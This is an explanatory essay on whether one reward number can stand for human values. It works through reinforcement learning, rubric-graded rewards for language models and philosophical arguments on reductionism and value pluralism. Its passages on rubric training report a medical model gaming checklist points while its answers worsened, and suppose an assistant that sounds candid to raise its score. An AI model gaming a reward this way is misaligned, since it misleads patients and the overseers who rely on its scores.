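# Can one reward signal stand for human values? Weak and strong reductionism

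## What it means to replace human values with one reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving a number, called the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the program to increase its total reward. The method became well known through board games such as backgammon and Go, where the rules determine who wins. Companies now use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, whose answers have no equivalent of a final score. A good answer may have to be true, useful and considerate at once, but training still requires a single number. Whether one number can represent all of these qualities depends first on what kind of thing a reward is.

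### Rewards over time

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, describes the basic set-up as a loop. The learning program, or agent, is in a state, which is its current situation. It takes an action, the environment (everything outside the agent) moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy. The reward is a scalar, meaning a single number, rather than a vector, which is a list of numbers. Murphy notes that most of the literature also assumes a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and at most the next state.

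Suppose a clinic's scheduling program sends three messages to a patient who cannot make her Tuesday appointment. The state is the messages so far and the clinic's calendar, and an action is the program's next message. One policy first asks her which days would suit. The question earns −1 because it takes up her time, the offer of a matching slot earns 0, and the confirmed booking earns 10. A second policy immediately offers the first free slot. It earns 4 for a prompt answer and then 0 twice, because the slot does not suit her and the exchange ends without a booking. The rewards add up to 9 for asking first and 4 for the quick offer.

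Designers often discount later rewards before adding. They choose a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiply each reward by γ once for every step of delay, so that the total, or return, over three steps is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃

With γ at 0.9, asking first returns −1 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 7.1, and the quick offer still returns 4. With γ at 0.5, asking first returns only 1.5, so the quick offer is better. The order flips at a γ of about 0.71, although the patient, the clinic and the rewards stay the same. Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the total finite when an interaction could go on forever, and it favors reaching a goal sooner. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. Murphy leaves the choice of γ to the designer, as he does the choice of reward. A list of rewards therefore doesn't fully specify what a designer wants without a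 rule for adding them up.

The return can also depend on chance. If the patient confirms in only eight of ten such exchanges, and the last reward is otherwise 0, asking first has an expected return of −1 + 0.8 × 8.1 = 5.48 at a γ of 0.9. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

### Reward, preference, utility and value

Researchers in reinforcement learning call that expected return the "value" of a policy, which is confusing here. The 5.48 above is a forecast of the policy's points. In the ordinary sense, a value is something people take to matter, such as honesty, and they can argue about what it requires of them.

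A preference is a ranking of one option over another. A nurse who reads two draft letters and would rather send the second has a preference, even if she can't name the value behind it. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the preferred outcome always gets the higher number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard version, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed for choices under risk. In this version, the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If someone multiplies all the utilities by 3 and adds 50, they still represent the same preferences, so a utility of 80 does not mean "twice as good" as a utility of 40.

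Unlike all of these, a reward is a signal given to a learner at each step. Bowling and colleagues show how to get from a utility function to a reward. Suppose every history, meaning the full record of what the agent has observed and done, has a utility. The designer can then set the reward at each step to the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far, and the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But calculating the reward may require remembering everything that has happened, so a utility function does not guarantee a Markov reward.

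Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, make the same separation with two characters, a designer named Alice and a learning agent named Bob. Alice has a task in mind and writes a reward function to get Bob to do it. The paper suggests treating the reward as a way to convey the task, and leaving Alice to decide what the task is. She may know a great deal about the task that Bob cannot perceive, and she may find it hard to put a value on what she knows. The paper cites an earlier remark about the difficulty of putting a dollar figure on a scuffed wall or a dropped fork. Bob can therefore maximize his reward perfectly and still fail at what Alice wanted, because she made a mistake when writing the reward function.

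### Two hypotheses about reward

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. As Bowling and colleagues report it, the claim is that we can describe every goal or purpose well as the pursuit of the highest expected total of a single number, the reward, which the agent receives over time. The appointment example contains each element: a single number per step, a sum over steps, and an average over chance outcomes.

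As Murphy observes, how much the claim asserts depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues read a goal as a preference ordering over histories, and they prove which conditions that ordering must meet for a Markov reward to reproduce it. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, however, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that preferences are one language for describing goals and that there are probably others. Turning a hospital's aims into a ranking may therefore lose something even before anyone writes a reward.

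The second hypothesis came seventeen years later, in *Reward is Enough* (2021) by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton. It holds that we can understand an agent's intelligence, and the abilities that go with it, as means of getting as much reward as possible from its environment. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) quote and then dispute this hypothesis in *Scalar reward is not enough*. The hypothesis doesn't specify the kind of reward, but Vamplew and colleagues show from other passages that Silver and his co-authors mean a scalar one and think it can already represent weighted combinations of objectives.

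The two claims are easy to confuse. The 2004 hypothesis is that anything properly called a goal can be described as reward maximization. The 2021 hypothesis is that maximizing reward in a rich enough environment is enough to produce intelligence, because an agent will need perception, language, social skill and other abilities to do it, and so will develop them. One of the 2021 paper's examples shows the difference. Silver and his co-authors suggest that a kitchen robot might maximize its user's healthy eating, the user's positive feedback, or some measure of the user's endorphin levels. If they are right, a robot could become a capable cook by maximizing any of the three. But the three robots would presumably serve different dinners, and the hypothesis gives no reason to think that any of them would serve what the user would want on reflection.

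Someone could also accept the older claim and doubt the newer one, because a reward can describe a goal without giving a learner any practical way to reach it. Sutton made a similar distinction in an interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), saying that reward is enough to specify the problem but that the methods for solving it are another matter. The two claims support each other if one adds computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. All goals would then be reward maximization, and, as Bowling and colleagues remark, solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI.

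In the same interview, Sutton granted that the idea of reward can seem reductionist, even demeaning, but answered that people may simply be very complicated reward maximizers. A developer who trains a product on one number doesn't have to accept that view. Using the number for a purpose (weak reductionism) commits the developer to less than claiming that everything people value reduces to it (strong reductionism). Either hypothesis implies at most that a suitable reward exists, not that any particular reward is suitable, so a company still has to find one.

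### How language models get their reward

For a language model, the state is the user's query and the action is the response. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on automatic grading, assigns a scalar s(x, y) to each response y to a query x, and training raises the average of s over many queries and the model's own responses. In this simple form, the whole response receives a single reward, so discounting is unnecessary. What training rewards depends on where s comes from. Developers currently have three main sources for s, which differ in where they merge many judgments into one.

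The oldest of these for chatbots is human comparison. People read two responses to the same query and pick the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgments and give any new response a numerical score. In a variant that *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) also lists, an AI system supplies the feedback. With human comparisons, the reader does the first merging. She may weigh accuracy against tone and length, but she reports only one choice. Training then pools the choices of many readers into one network.

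Automatic checks need far less merging. A compiler can test whether code compiles, and an answer checker can test whether a sum is right. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), reinforcement learning has improved language models most where such checks exist.

No such checker is available for advice, explanation or a letter to a patient, so a judge model with a rubric has taken its place. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response, and the judge is another language model that decides which criteria the response meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tries two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the first, the judge evaluates each criterion separately, and a formula combines the results. In the second, the judge receives the whole list and returns one overall score, so it weighs the criteria internally and there is no formula to inspect.

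The formulas vary. *RubricArmor* counts all criteria equally and uses the fraction that the response satisfies. *EvoRubrics* (2026) gives each criterion a weight, negative for faults, and normalizes the total. *V-Rubrics* (2026) blends a rubric score with an automatic check of the final answer,

R = αR_ans + (1 − α)R_rub

where α, between 0 and 1, fixes how much the answer counts against the rest. It also lets certain faults cancel the credit altogether. Each of these is a decision about how much one good thing is worth in terms of another, and someone has to make it.

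Scoring responses against several criteria and combining the results into one reward is cheap. In a demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026), prompts had between seven and eight expert-written criteria on average, and a judge model turned the verdicts on them into one score per response. The judging for the whole training run cost about 12 dollars. On prompts outside the training set, the number of responses with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. That result comes from the best of ten checkpoints, and a follow-up with a different judge found a change in the same direction but was inconclusive.

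Combining the verdicts into one number loses information. Suppose a rubric for hospital letters gives 3 points for stating the test result, 2 for explaining the next step and 1 for acknowledging the patient's worry. A letter that only states the result scores 3 out of 6, and so does a letter that explains the next step and acknowledges the worry but never mentions the result. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) raise this general problem with summed points in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. They propose using a statistical model from test scoring that treats the pattern of verdicts as evidence about an underlying quality, but the model's estimate is still a single number.

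*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that merging separate criteria into one reward can make a medical model's answers worse. Its training rewarded a model for meeting checklist criteria, and points for one criterion could make up for another, so the model could miss the central decision and earn the points back with material nobody had asked for. On physician-written criteria that were not used in training, the appropriateness of its answers fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A judge that saw no rubric preferred the model without this training. Grouping the same criteria into units that a response had to satisfy as a whole recovered a third of the loss, and having a judge score the whole list together recovered nearly 40 percent. Because the criteria had not changed, this part of the loss came from how their scores were added up.

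### An assistant that writes to patients

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft replies to patients' messages. Reviewers give each draft two scores from 0 to 10, one for candor (how fully and plainly it states what the hospital knows) and one for kindness (how much care it shows for the patient). The developers want to train the model further using a single reward.

A patient writes to ask about her scan, which shows a mass that may be cancer. The first draft of the reply says so in two sentences and gives the odds. Reviewers give it 9 for candor and 4 for kindness. The second draft is warm and promises that the doctor will talk everything through with her, but leaves out the word "cancer". It gets 4 for candor and 9 for kindness. If the developers add the scores, both drafts total 13 and training favors neither. If they count candor twice, the first draft leads by 22 to 17, and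 if they count kindness twice, the second leads by the same margin. A third draft, with 6 for each, has the lowest unweighted total, 12, though an experienced doctor might consider it the only one fit to send.

The developers could start training on the sum right away, but it would be a fair substitute only if an assistant that pursued it ended up writing the replies that the hospital, valuing both candor and kindness, would want its patients to receive. It is unclear whether any number of points for kindness can make up for a missing diagnosis, or whether one reviewer's 7 means the same as another's. A patient who writes five times may need something from the whole correspondence that no score for a single reply measures. The assistant may also find ways to sound candid that raise the score without leaving the patient better informed.

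## Decide which claim is being made: weak or strong reductionism

Suppose the hospital trains its assistant on the sum of the candor and kindness scores. The hospital's director could defend this by saying that the sum is a convenient training target and that doctors will go on judging letters as they always have. Or she could say that a good letter is just a letter with a high sum, so anyone who complains about a high-scoring letter must be mistaken. One bad letter with a high score would refute the second claim but only slightly weaken the first, which allows for errors.

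### Two claims about one number

A discourse about value is a way of talking and reasoning about what matters, with its own terms and standards, such as doctors' talk of duties to patients or economists' talk of preferences. Weak reductionism is the view that one discourse should take priority for a stated purpose, while the others keep their own meaning and authority. A director who calls the sum convenient is a weak reductionist. Strong reductionism is the view that every true claim of the other discourses can be stated or fully explained in the terms of the privileged one. A director who equates the sum with goodness holds this view.

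Neither label seems to have an established meaning in debates about value, so these definitions are specific to this report. Philosophers of science use similar terms to describe how one scientific theory relates to another. For example, PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing, lists work on a continuum from strong to weak reduction.

A person can hold either claim without the other. A director could believe that only patients' welfare matters in the end and still refuse to train on a welfare score, because every available measure of welfare is crude. Her deputy could believe that candor and kindness are separate obligations and still train on the sum of their scores, because when he tried it on routine letters, it picked the ones doctors would send. Strong reductionism also leaves open what everything reduces to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* notes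 that reductionism as such is neutral on this. Bishop Berkeley, for example, reduced tables and chairs to ideas in minds. A strong reductionist about value could likewise choose welfare, duty or virtue as the base.

Published work often leaves unclear which of the two claims is being made. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) assessed papers on value alignment against a list of questions. They added the question of whether a paper defines or engages with human values only later, because they had at first assumed that such papers would engage with them. Researchers commonly define values as preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticizes this approach, says that some adopt it explicitly and others assume it under the name of "reward" or "utility". According to Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*,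 the approach usually comes with the assumption that aligning a machine with people's preferences thereby aligns it with their values. A developer can find a preference score useful without making this assumption.

### What a reduction has to achieve

In *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, Butterfield and Gomes (2020) describe reduction as a way to try to legitimize a discourse that seems problematic by deriving it from an unproblematic one. Ethics is one of their examples. People argue about what "good" and "right" refer to, whereas facts about what satisfies human desires look easier to establish. To reduce ethics to such facts, a philosopher has to define ethical terms in factual language and then derive ethical claims from the facts and definitions together.

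The same test applies to a score. Write S for everything true about reviewers' scores, K for the true claims about kindness, and D for a set of definitions linking the two. Kindness reduces to scores if

S + D ⊢ K

where ⊢ means that K follows by logic alone. D might contain the definition "a letter is kind if and only if reviewers give it at least 7". One of the claims in K is presumably that a kind letter doesn't frighten a patient into a quick decision. That follows only if reviewers always give such letters less than 7. If they sometimes miss the pressure, the reductionist has to find a better definition or give up the claim about kindness.

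In Butterfield and Gomes's sense, a definition doesn't have to match what people previously meant by a term. They also follow the philosopher Ernest Nagel in accepting reductions that slightly correct the original theory. For example, by Galileo's law, bodies near the earth fall with constant acceleration. Newton's theory implies that the acceleration grows by a tiny amount as they fall, but Nagel still counts Galileo's law as reduced to Newton's theory. A strong reductionist about value could similarly revise a few ordinary beliefs about kindness. But if her definition counted frightening patients into treatment as kind, most people would say that she was no longer talking about kindness.

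Nagel wanted a reduction to explain as well as to imply. A clerk could list the reference number of every kind letter in the hospital's archive, then define a kind letter as one on the list. The definition would be correct for the whole archive, but it wouldn't explain why any of the letters is kind. Nagel would exclude it because he required definitions to be reasonably short and unified enough to help explain. The same objection can be made against a trained reward model, even when its predictions are right, because its formula for a good letter involves a vast number of learned parameters.

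Reductions also differ in whether they keep the thing they reduce. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some identify it with something else and others eliminate it. A director who says that being a good letter is the same as having a high sum still thinks that some letters are good. An eliminativist would say that there are only scores, and that it was a mistake to call any letter good.

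Butterfield and Gomes describe three problems that a reduction can face. Scarcity means that no adequate definition exists. The philosopher G. E. Moore, for example, believed that "good" could not be adequately defined in terms of natural facts. Faithlessness means that a definition misses the meaning of a term or brings in claims foreign to it. Plenitude means that many definitions work equally well and the choice among them is arbitrary. Their main example comes from arithmetic, where mathematicians can define the whole numbers as sets in several ways. In Ernst Zermelo's version the number 3 has 2 as its only member, and in John von Neumann's it has 0, 1 and 2. Both versions yield correct arithmetic, but they differ on whether 1 is a member of 3, which is not a question about arithmetic. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded that all such reductions are wrong.

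Defining kindness by scores has the same problem. The hospital could use the reviewers' average score, their lowest score or the patient's own rating. Each definition implies odd claims, such as that a letter became kinder when a lenient reviewer took over the shift.

Having many possible utility functions is harmless when they differ only in scale, like the choice between feet and meters. But giving candor double weight changed the ranking. It put the blunt draft about the scan ahead of the warm one, when equal weights had tied them.

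A correlation between scores and kindness is not enough for a reduction. Butterfield and Gomes, following the philosopher David Lewis, use the example of pain to show what else is needed. In everyday psychology, we identify pain by its role. For instance, injury typically causes it, and it makes people cry out. If neuroscientists find that the firing of certain nerve fibers plays exactly that role in humans, we can deduce that human pain is the firing of those fibers, rather than guess it from the fact that the two occur together. We can't make the same argument for the kindness score because it doesn't do what kindness does, since the patient takes comfort from the letter without ever seeing the score.

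Value may not reduce to facts about people's lives even if those facts fix it completely, so that two situations never differ in value unless they differ in some other way. List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, treats reduction as translation, in which every sentence of one language has an equivalent in another, with the logical relations among sentences preserved. If infinitely many situations are possible, the sets of situations are uncountable, meaning that no numbered list could include them all. The sentences of a language do fit on a numbered list, so almost all sets of situations have no sentence that describes them. The set of situations in which a letter is kind could be one of these.

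Butterfield and Gomes cite Beth's theorem, which seems to conflict with List's result because it implies that dependence and definability coincide in the standard languages of formal logic. But the theorem concerns a single theory that already covers both vocabularies. List doubts that anyone can assume such a theory for psychology and physics, and assuming one for value and ordinary fact is at least as doubtful. Someone can therefore believe that value depends entirely on welfare without having any way to translate one into the other.

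### Thermometers and hospital scores

Saying that heat reduces to the kinetic energy of molecules, a standard example of reduction, typically implies that heat is "nothing over and above" that energy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. A strong claim like this can be true and still be of no practical help. A nurse with a feverish patient still reads a thermometer, because the reduction gives her no way to measure the energy of each molecule, and she doesn't need one. An instrument can also be useful before anyone has a reduction, since doctors could use thermometers before physicists had explained heat in this way.

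A hospital can use a score to guide its decisions in the same way, without claiming that care is nothing but the score. The risk depends on which cases the score treats as the same. List describes a level of description as a way of sorting possibilities into classes and ignoring the differences within each class. The sum of candor and kindness puts the draft with 9 and 4 in the same class as the draft with 4 and 9. That may do no harm in a report on whether letters improved between March and April, but it is a serious problem for a doctor choosing between the two drafts for a patient who may have cancer.

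### Measuring, training, deciding and justifying

A weak reductionist therefore has to say what the number is for. In a monthly report, a reviewer's overly generous and overly strict scores may cancel out, so the average can still show whether letters are getting better. The hospital only has to make sure that the reviewers' standards don't drift.

Training puts more strain on the number. A learning algorithm shifts the assistant toward whichever letters score highest, including kinds of letter that no reviewer has seen before. A score that ranked last month's letters correctly may misrank the ones that the assistant learns to write. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows one way to make the assumptions visible. It keeps a separate reward for each value and assumes that an agent's overall value system is a weighted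 sum of them. For the hospital that would be

R = w₁ × candor + w₂ × kindness

where w₁ and w₂ give the importance of each value. Because the separate rewards remain available, a critic can change the weights and see which letters move up. The paper adds that one can read its framework as a form of utilitarianism in which values are different sources of good. That is a substantive theory of value, and a hospital could use the formula without accepting it.

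Individual errors matter more when choosing which draft to send than in a monthly report, because a good average doesn't help the patient who gets the wrong letter. The top-ranked draft has to be acceptable every time, or someone has to be able to overrule the ranking.

A total score can't justify the letter afterward on its own. If a patient complains that the hospital hid her diagnosis, telling her that the letter scored 13 doesn't explain why other values outweighed candor. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes a related criticism of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward from people's behavior. According to the paper, human values form a hierarchy, which a utility function flattens into a single measure of how much a person values each outcome. A doctor may be candid so that her patient can decide about her own treatment,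 but the total doesn't record that reason. If the hospital treated the score as sufficient justification for every letter, doctors' appeals to candor would lose their authority, and the hospital's position would no longer be weak reductionism.

### Several reductions of "good"

In *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, Muehlhauser doubts that moral terms have one correct reduction. He begins with the puzzle of whether a tree that falls with nobody around makes a sound. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if "sound" means an experience of hearing. People who disagree about the tree have nothing left to dispute once they say which meaning they intend. Muehlhauser treats moral words the same way. The neuroscientist Sam Harris uses "better" for what tends to maximize the well-being of conscious creatures. The philosopher Peter Railton uses "best" for what a rational and fully informed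 agent would approve of, counting everyone's interests equally. Evidence can answer moral questions asked in either sense. Muehlhauser does reject some definitions, such as the theologian Bill Craig's definition of "ought" in terms of God's approval, which he rejects because he thinks there is no God for it to refer to.

This allows a reward designer to stipulate a definition. The hospital can announce that, for training, "good letter" means a letter with a high sum. A critic might still ask whether such a letter is really good. Moore argued that this question always makes sense, whatever natural fact a philosopher equates with goodness. Muehlhauser replies that the question is out of place once the speaker has said what the word means in that discussion.

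His reply covers only the stipulated meaning, and he suspects that no stipulated "ought" matches what the speaker had in mind. For the meaning people have in mind, he uses a response from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this view, the ordinary notion of good corresponds to a huge, complicated function whose structure people can't see, which is why every simple definition seems to leave something out. A reduction might then exist even though nobody could write it down as a reward.

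The comparison with sound also fails when people have to act together. Suppose one hospital manager calls a letter good if it improves well-being, and another calls it good if a fully informed patient would approve of it. Even after they clear up the misunderstanding and agree on every fact, they still have to choose one letter to send. Which definition to build into the assistant is itself a question of value. Muehlhauser recognizes the danger. He writes that people often don't know what they want, and are unlikely to get it if someone remakes the world according to their current best guess. He proposes to study the thinking behind people's moral questions, but admits that the details are still unknown. In the meantime, his pluralism supports using a stipulated number for a purpose, but not the claim that other talk of value reduces to that number.

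### A single utility without a bottom level

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski objects to reduction in a different direction, from the things people care about down to physics. In the view he criticizes, which he calls "reductive utility", a rational agent has beliefs about complete physical states of the universe and assigns each state a utility that a computer could calculate to any desired precision. If the agent cares about beauty, its utility function has to detect beauty in an arrangement of particles.

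Demski prefers a framework named after Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which attaches utilities directly to events that the agent can think about. The agent doesn't need a complete description of the world, but its utilities must stay consistent when it divides an event into cases. Let E be the event that a patient opens a candid letter. Suppose that she has company with probability 0.6, which has a utility of 8, and is alone with probability 0.4, which has a utility of 3. Then

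U(E) = 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6

and nobody has had to describe the hospital's atoms or the rest of the patient's life.

Demski also argues against requiring that a computer be able to calculate the utility of a whole world. In his example, an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that checks the days one by one can never return −10, because the agent might still press the button tomorrow. But an agent that assigns probability p to ever pressing the button can calculate its expected utility as 10p − 10(1 − p), which is 6 when p is 0.8, and revise p as the days pass.

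A critical reviewer commenting below the post agrees that defining utility on particles is a problem, but finds the solution incomplete because Demski doesn't say in what language the agent describes events, or how observations should change the utilities of those events. The reviewer also changes the button example so that a randomly chosen computer program presses the button when it finishes running. No computer can calculate p in that case, so switching to events doesn't always help. Demski later wrote that he had set up a "false dichotomy" by conflating separate points about beliefs, utilities and computability.

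Demski's account is useful when a designer chooses what to reward. The hospital can give points when a patient understands her result, without first translating understanding into physics. But Demski still assigns a single number to each event, so his argument leaves open whether candor and kindness reduce to a common utility or only share one for some purpose.

### Models simpler than people

A more sweeping argument in the AI alignment literature would count against every practical reward. Its supporters argue that because people are complex systems, no mathematical model with vastly fewer independent parts than a person can adequately capture human values. A model complex enough to do so, such as a whole-brain simulation, might itself suffer. Supporters conclude that developers should combine several theories of human values, so that each covers some of what the others miss.

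One reply is that a model only needs to preserve the decisions at stake. A model that rates each letter by the lower of its two scores gives the three drafts about the scan 4, 4 and 6, so it picks the balanced one, which an experienced doctor might also choose. It gets this choice right even though it leaves out almost everything about doctors and patients.

The same model can go wrong on the next message. A patient asks where to park. One reply gives only clear directions, and reviewers give it 9 for candor and 4 for kindness. Another is friendly but vague, and gets 5 for each. The vague reply wins because its lower score is 5 and the clear reply's is 4, and the patient has to drive around looking for parking. A developer who defends a simple model in this way has to say which decisions it is for and test it across all of them. That becomes harder as the assistant takes on new kinds of message,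 which strengthens the argument from complexity. Combining theories doesn't remove the difficulty, because the assistant still has to choose between two drafts of a letter when the theories rank them differently.

Complexity alone doesn't refute strong reductionism either. Yudkowsky's enormous function would be a reduction if it existed, although it would hardly meet Nagel's demand for something short and unified.

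### Questions that would settle each claim

Strong reductionism is false if there is even one true claim about value that nobody could restate or explain in terms of the reward, however well the assistant writes. Weak reductionism fails when the reward serves its stated purpose badly, and a hospital can find that out without a theory of what value is.

One claim can therefore be true while the other is false. Abel and colleagues point out that a reward cannot encode goals involving incomparable values, and mention happiness and justice as a possible pair. If such values exist, not everything people care about reduces to a reward, but the hospital's doctors may still be able to rank any two letters they meet. Conversely, a failure to learn the number counts only against using it, just as a failure to build a thermometer would not show that heat isn't molecular motion.

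| Question | What would refute "all value reduces to this number" | What would refute "this number will do for this purpose" |
|---|---|---|
| Are reasons preserved? | A true claim about why something matters that the number can neither express nor explain | The hospital has to give patients reasons, and the number has discarded them |
| Is there one scale? | Two options that are truly incomparable | Doctors cannot rank the letters that actually come up |
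| Can it express goals over time? | A genuine goal that no reward of the proposed kind can express | The task depends on earlier messages that the reward ignores |
| Can the number be learned? | Failure here would not refute it | The available judgments don't fix the number for the letters that matter |
| Does it survive optimization? | Failure here would not refute it | Scores keep rising in training while the letters get worse |

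## Check whether other talk of value reduces to preferences

Developers who want one number to represent everything people value usually start from preferences, which people express all the time. A hospital director who is a strong reductionist about preferences thinks that once patients and staff have ranked every possible letter, there is nothing more to learn about which letters are good.

### The case for preferences

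Theories that reduce value to one thing are much older than machine learning. The 18th-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham was a hedonist, who thought pleasure was the only thing good in itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* summarizes his view, the goodness of an outcome depends only on how intense its pleasures and pains are and how long they last. On this view, candor is good whenever it spares people more distress than it causes. Later changes made the theory easier to believe but harder to turn into a sum. When critics called it a doctrine fit for pigs, John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures, such as intellectual ones, are of a higher kind that no amount of bodily pleasure can equal. G. E. Moore later gave up the claim that pleasure is the only good.

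Desire-satisfaction theories hold that something is good for a person to the extent that it gives her what she wants. This keeps a single standard without tying it to a feeling. Suppose the patient with the mass wants to know whether it is cancer, although the answer will make her miserable and no treatment depends on it. A hedonist has to call the candid letter bad for her, but a desire theorist can call it good, and many people would agree. The theory also gives her a say over her own life, because a doctor who overrides her wishes can't claim to be serving her good without explaining why her wishes don't settle the matter.

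Preferences are also a simple way to explain what people do. If one term can explain honesty, generosity and fairness, there is less left to explain than if each needs its own term. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors, criticizes the approach but still calls the assumption that people act to satisfy their preferences "wildly successful". It credits that assumption as the foundation of modern economics and a wide influence on law, sociology and cognitive science.

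The reductionist can add that people settle conflicts between values by making choices. A doctor may insist that candor and kindness have nothing in common, but she still chooses which letter to send a patient. Suppose she is equally willing to send a letter that scores 8 for candor and 5 for kindness or one that scores 6 and 9. For letters like these, two points of candor are worth four points of kindness to her. If all her choices are consistent enough, a utility function will reproduce them, and the reductionist concludes that she had a common scale all along.

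That conclusion goes too far. A judge who sentences two offenders to three and five years has ranked their crimes on a single scale, but she did so by considering the injuries, the offenders' intentions and their records. The number of years doesn't explain why one crime was worse. Similarly, the doctor's choices show that she can rank letters, which is enough to build a score for some purpose. They don't show that her talk of candor and kindness derives from that ranking.

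### Berlin, Ross and Anderson on plural values

Value monism is the view that there is one fundamental value, and value pluralism the view that there are several, none reducible to another. Pluralism's best-known defender, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, begins *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969) by remarking that political theory exists only because people disagree about the ends of life. Where they agree on ends, only questions about means remain, and experts can settle those. By that standard, training the hospital's assistant would be purely technical only if everyone already agreed on what a letter to a patient is for.

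Later in the essay, in a passage reprinted as *Positive versus Negative Liberty*, Berlin calls it "demonstrably false" that some single formula could harmonize all human ends. He writes that there are many ends, and not all of them are compatible even in principle. He also insists that a person who gives up freedom for the sake of equality has lost freedom, even if she was right to do it. A doctor who softens a diagnosis for a patient in crisis may be right to do so, but the patient has still gone without the truth, and that loss doesn't show in the sum of the two scores.

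But conflict alone doesn't establish pluralism. A hedonist with one free evening can't go to both a concert and a dinner, even though she wants only pleasure from either. The pluralist has to show that even when people choose well, they lose something different in kind from what they gain. Berlin's remark about lost freedom asserts such a loss but doesn't prove it. His readers still disagree about what he meant, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds many ambiguities in his account of value pluralism.

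The British philosopher W. D. Ross made a more exact argument in response to Moore, who accepted several kinds of good but held that the right act is always the one that produces the most good overall. In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, Ross wrote that this view "seems to simplify unduly our relations to our fellows", because it treats other people only as possible beneficiaries of what we do. Other people can also be our creditors, children or friends, or people to whom we have made a promise. For Ross, each of these relations is the basis of a prima facie duty, which counts toward what a person ought to do but can give way to a weightier duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) describes this idea as the most innovative part of his theory.

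Suppose a nurse has time to write only one letter. She has promised one patient a reply by Friday, and a second patient, whom she has promised nothing, would benefit just as much from one. If only benefit counts, she may as well toss a coin. Ross would say that she owes the letter to the first patient. He places telling the truth under the same duty of fidelity as keeping promises, so the hospital also owes its patients candor. A kinder letter doesn't fulfill that duty unless the patient agrees to accept kindness in place of candor.

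Elizabeth Anderson, whose book *Value in Ethics and Economics* is a common reference for pluralists in AI research, ties values to social roles. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites her for the point that one person has different goals and obligations as a parent and as an employee, and for the claim that putting values on a common measure is hard or impossible in some settings. This is a moderate pluralism, because it allows that people do measure their values against one another in other settings, where a designer could use a single score.

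### Rewriting duties as rankings

The reductionist can reply to Ross that if promises matter, the ranking of outcomes should account for them. The outcome in which the nurse writes to the second patient is then worse than it looked, because it includes a broken promise. Philosophers call this move consequentializing. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative has a better outcome. To consequentialize another moral theory is to rank outcomes so that consequentialism implies the same verdicts as that theory.

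A simple procedure often produces such a ranking. The consequentializer asks which acts the original theory permits in each situation and ranks their outcomes above those of the acts it forbids. This works because an act's outcome includes everything that would be true if someone performed it, even the act itself. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder 2017) describes how even an absolute ban on lying can be treated this way, with each person assigning infinite disvalue to her own lies.

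If the procedure always worked, a designer could argue that some ranking captures any moral view that people hold. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that it doesn't always work, even under generous assumptions. He counts the whole resulting world as the outcome and lets "the good" mean whatever ought to be maximized. Let A be a finite set of worlds that a person i can bring about, and let Rᵢ(A) be the worlds in A that a moral theory permits her to choose. The theory counts as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that Rᵢ(A) always consists of the top-ranked members of A. Brown proves that this is the case if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

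- Agent neutrality: Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A) for any two people i and j.
- No moral dilemmas: Rᵢ(A) is never empty.
- Dominance: if x and y are both available in A and in B, and x is right and y wrong in A, then y is not right in B.

Many people believe that a doctor must not deceive her own patient, even to stop a colleague from deceiving his. This belief violates agent neutrality. Suppose either Dr. Shah or Dr. Lind will deceive a patient, and each could decide which of them does it. Under this rule, each should choose the world in which the other deceives a patient. No single ranking can put each of these worlds above the other.

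Consequentializers often respond by giving each person her own ranking of outcomes. Brown objects that this leaves no single thing that everyone ought to maximize. The objection matters little to the hospital's developers, who are writing a reward for one assistant and can penalize that assistant's own deceptions. But it is a serious problem for anyone who claims that everyone's duties follow from one ranking.

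Moral dilemmas cause a different problem. If a hospital absolutely forbids both withholding a diagnosis and causing panic, then every letter to a patient who will panic at her diagnosis is wrong. But a complete ranking of finitely many letters always has at least one at the top. Some philosophers reply that a theory with such dilemmas is implausible anyway, and Brown doubts that they exist. Others propose a ranking that runs in a circle, with letter A above B, B above C and C above A, so that each letter has a better alternative. A utility function couldn't represent that ranking, since three numbers can't each be larger than the next all the way around.

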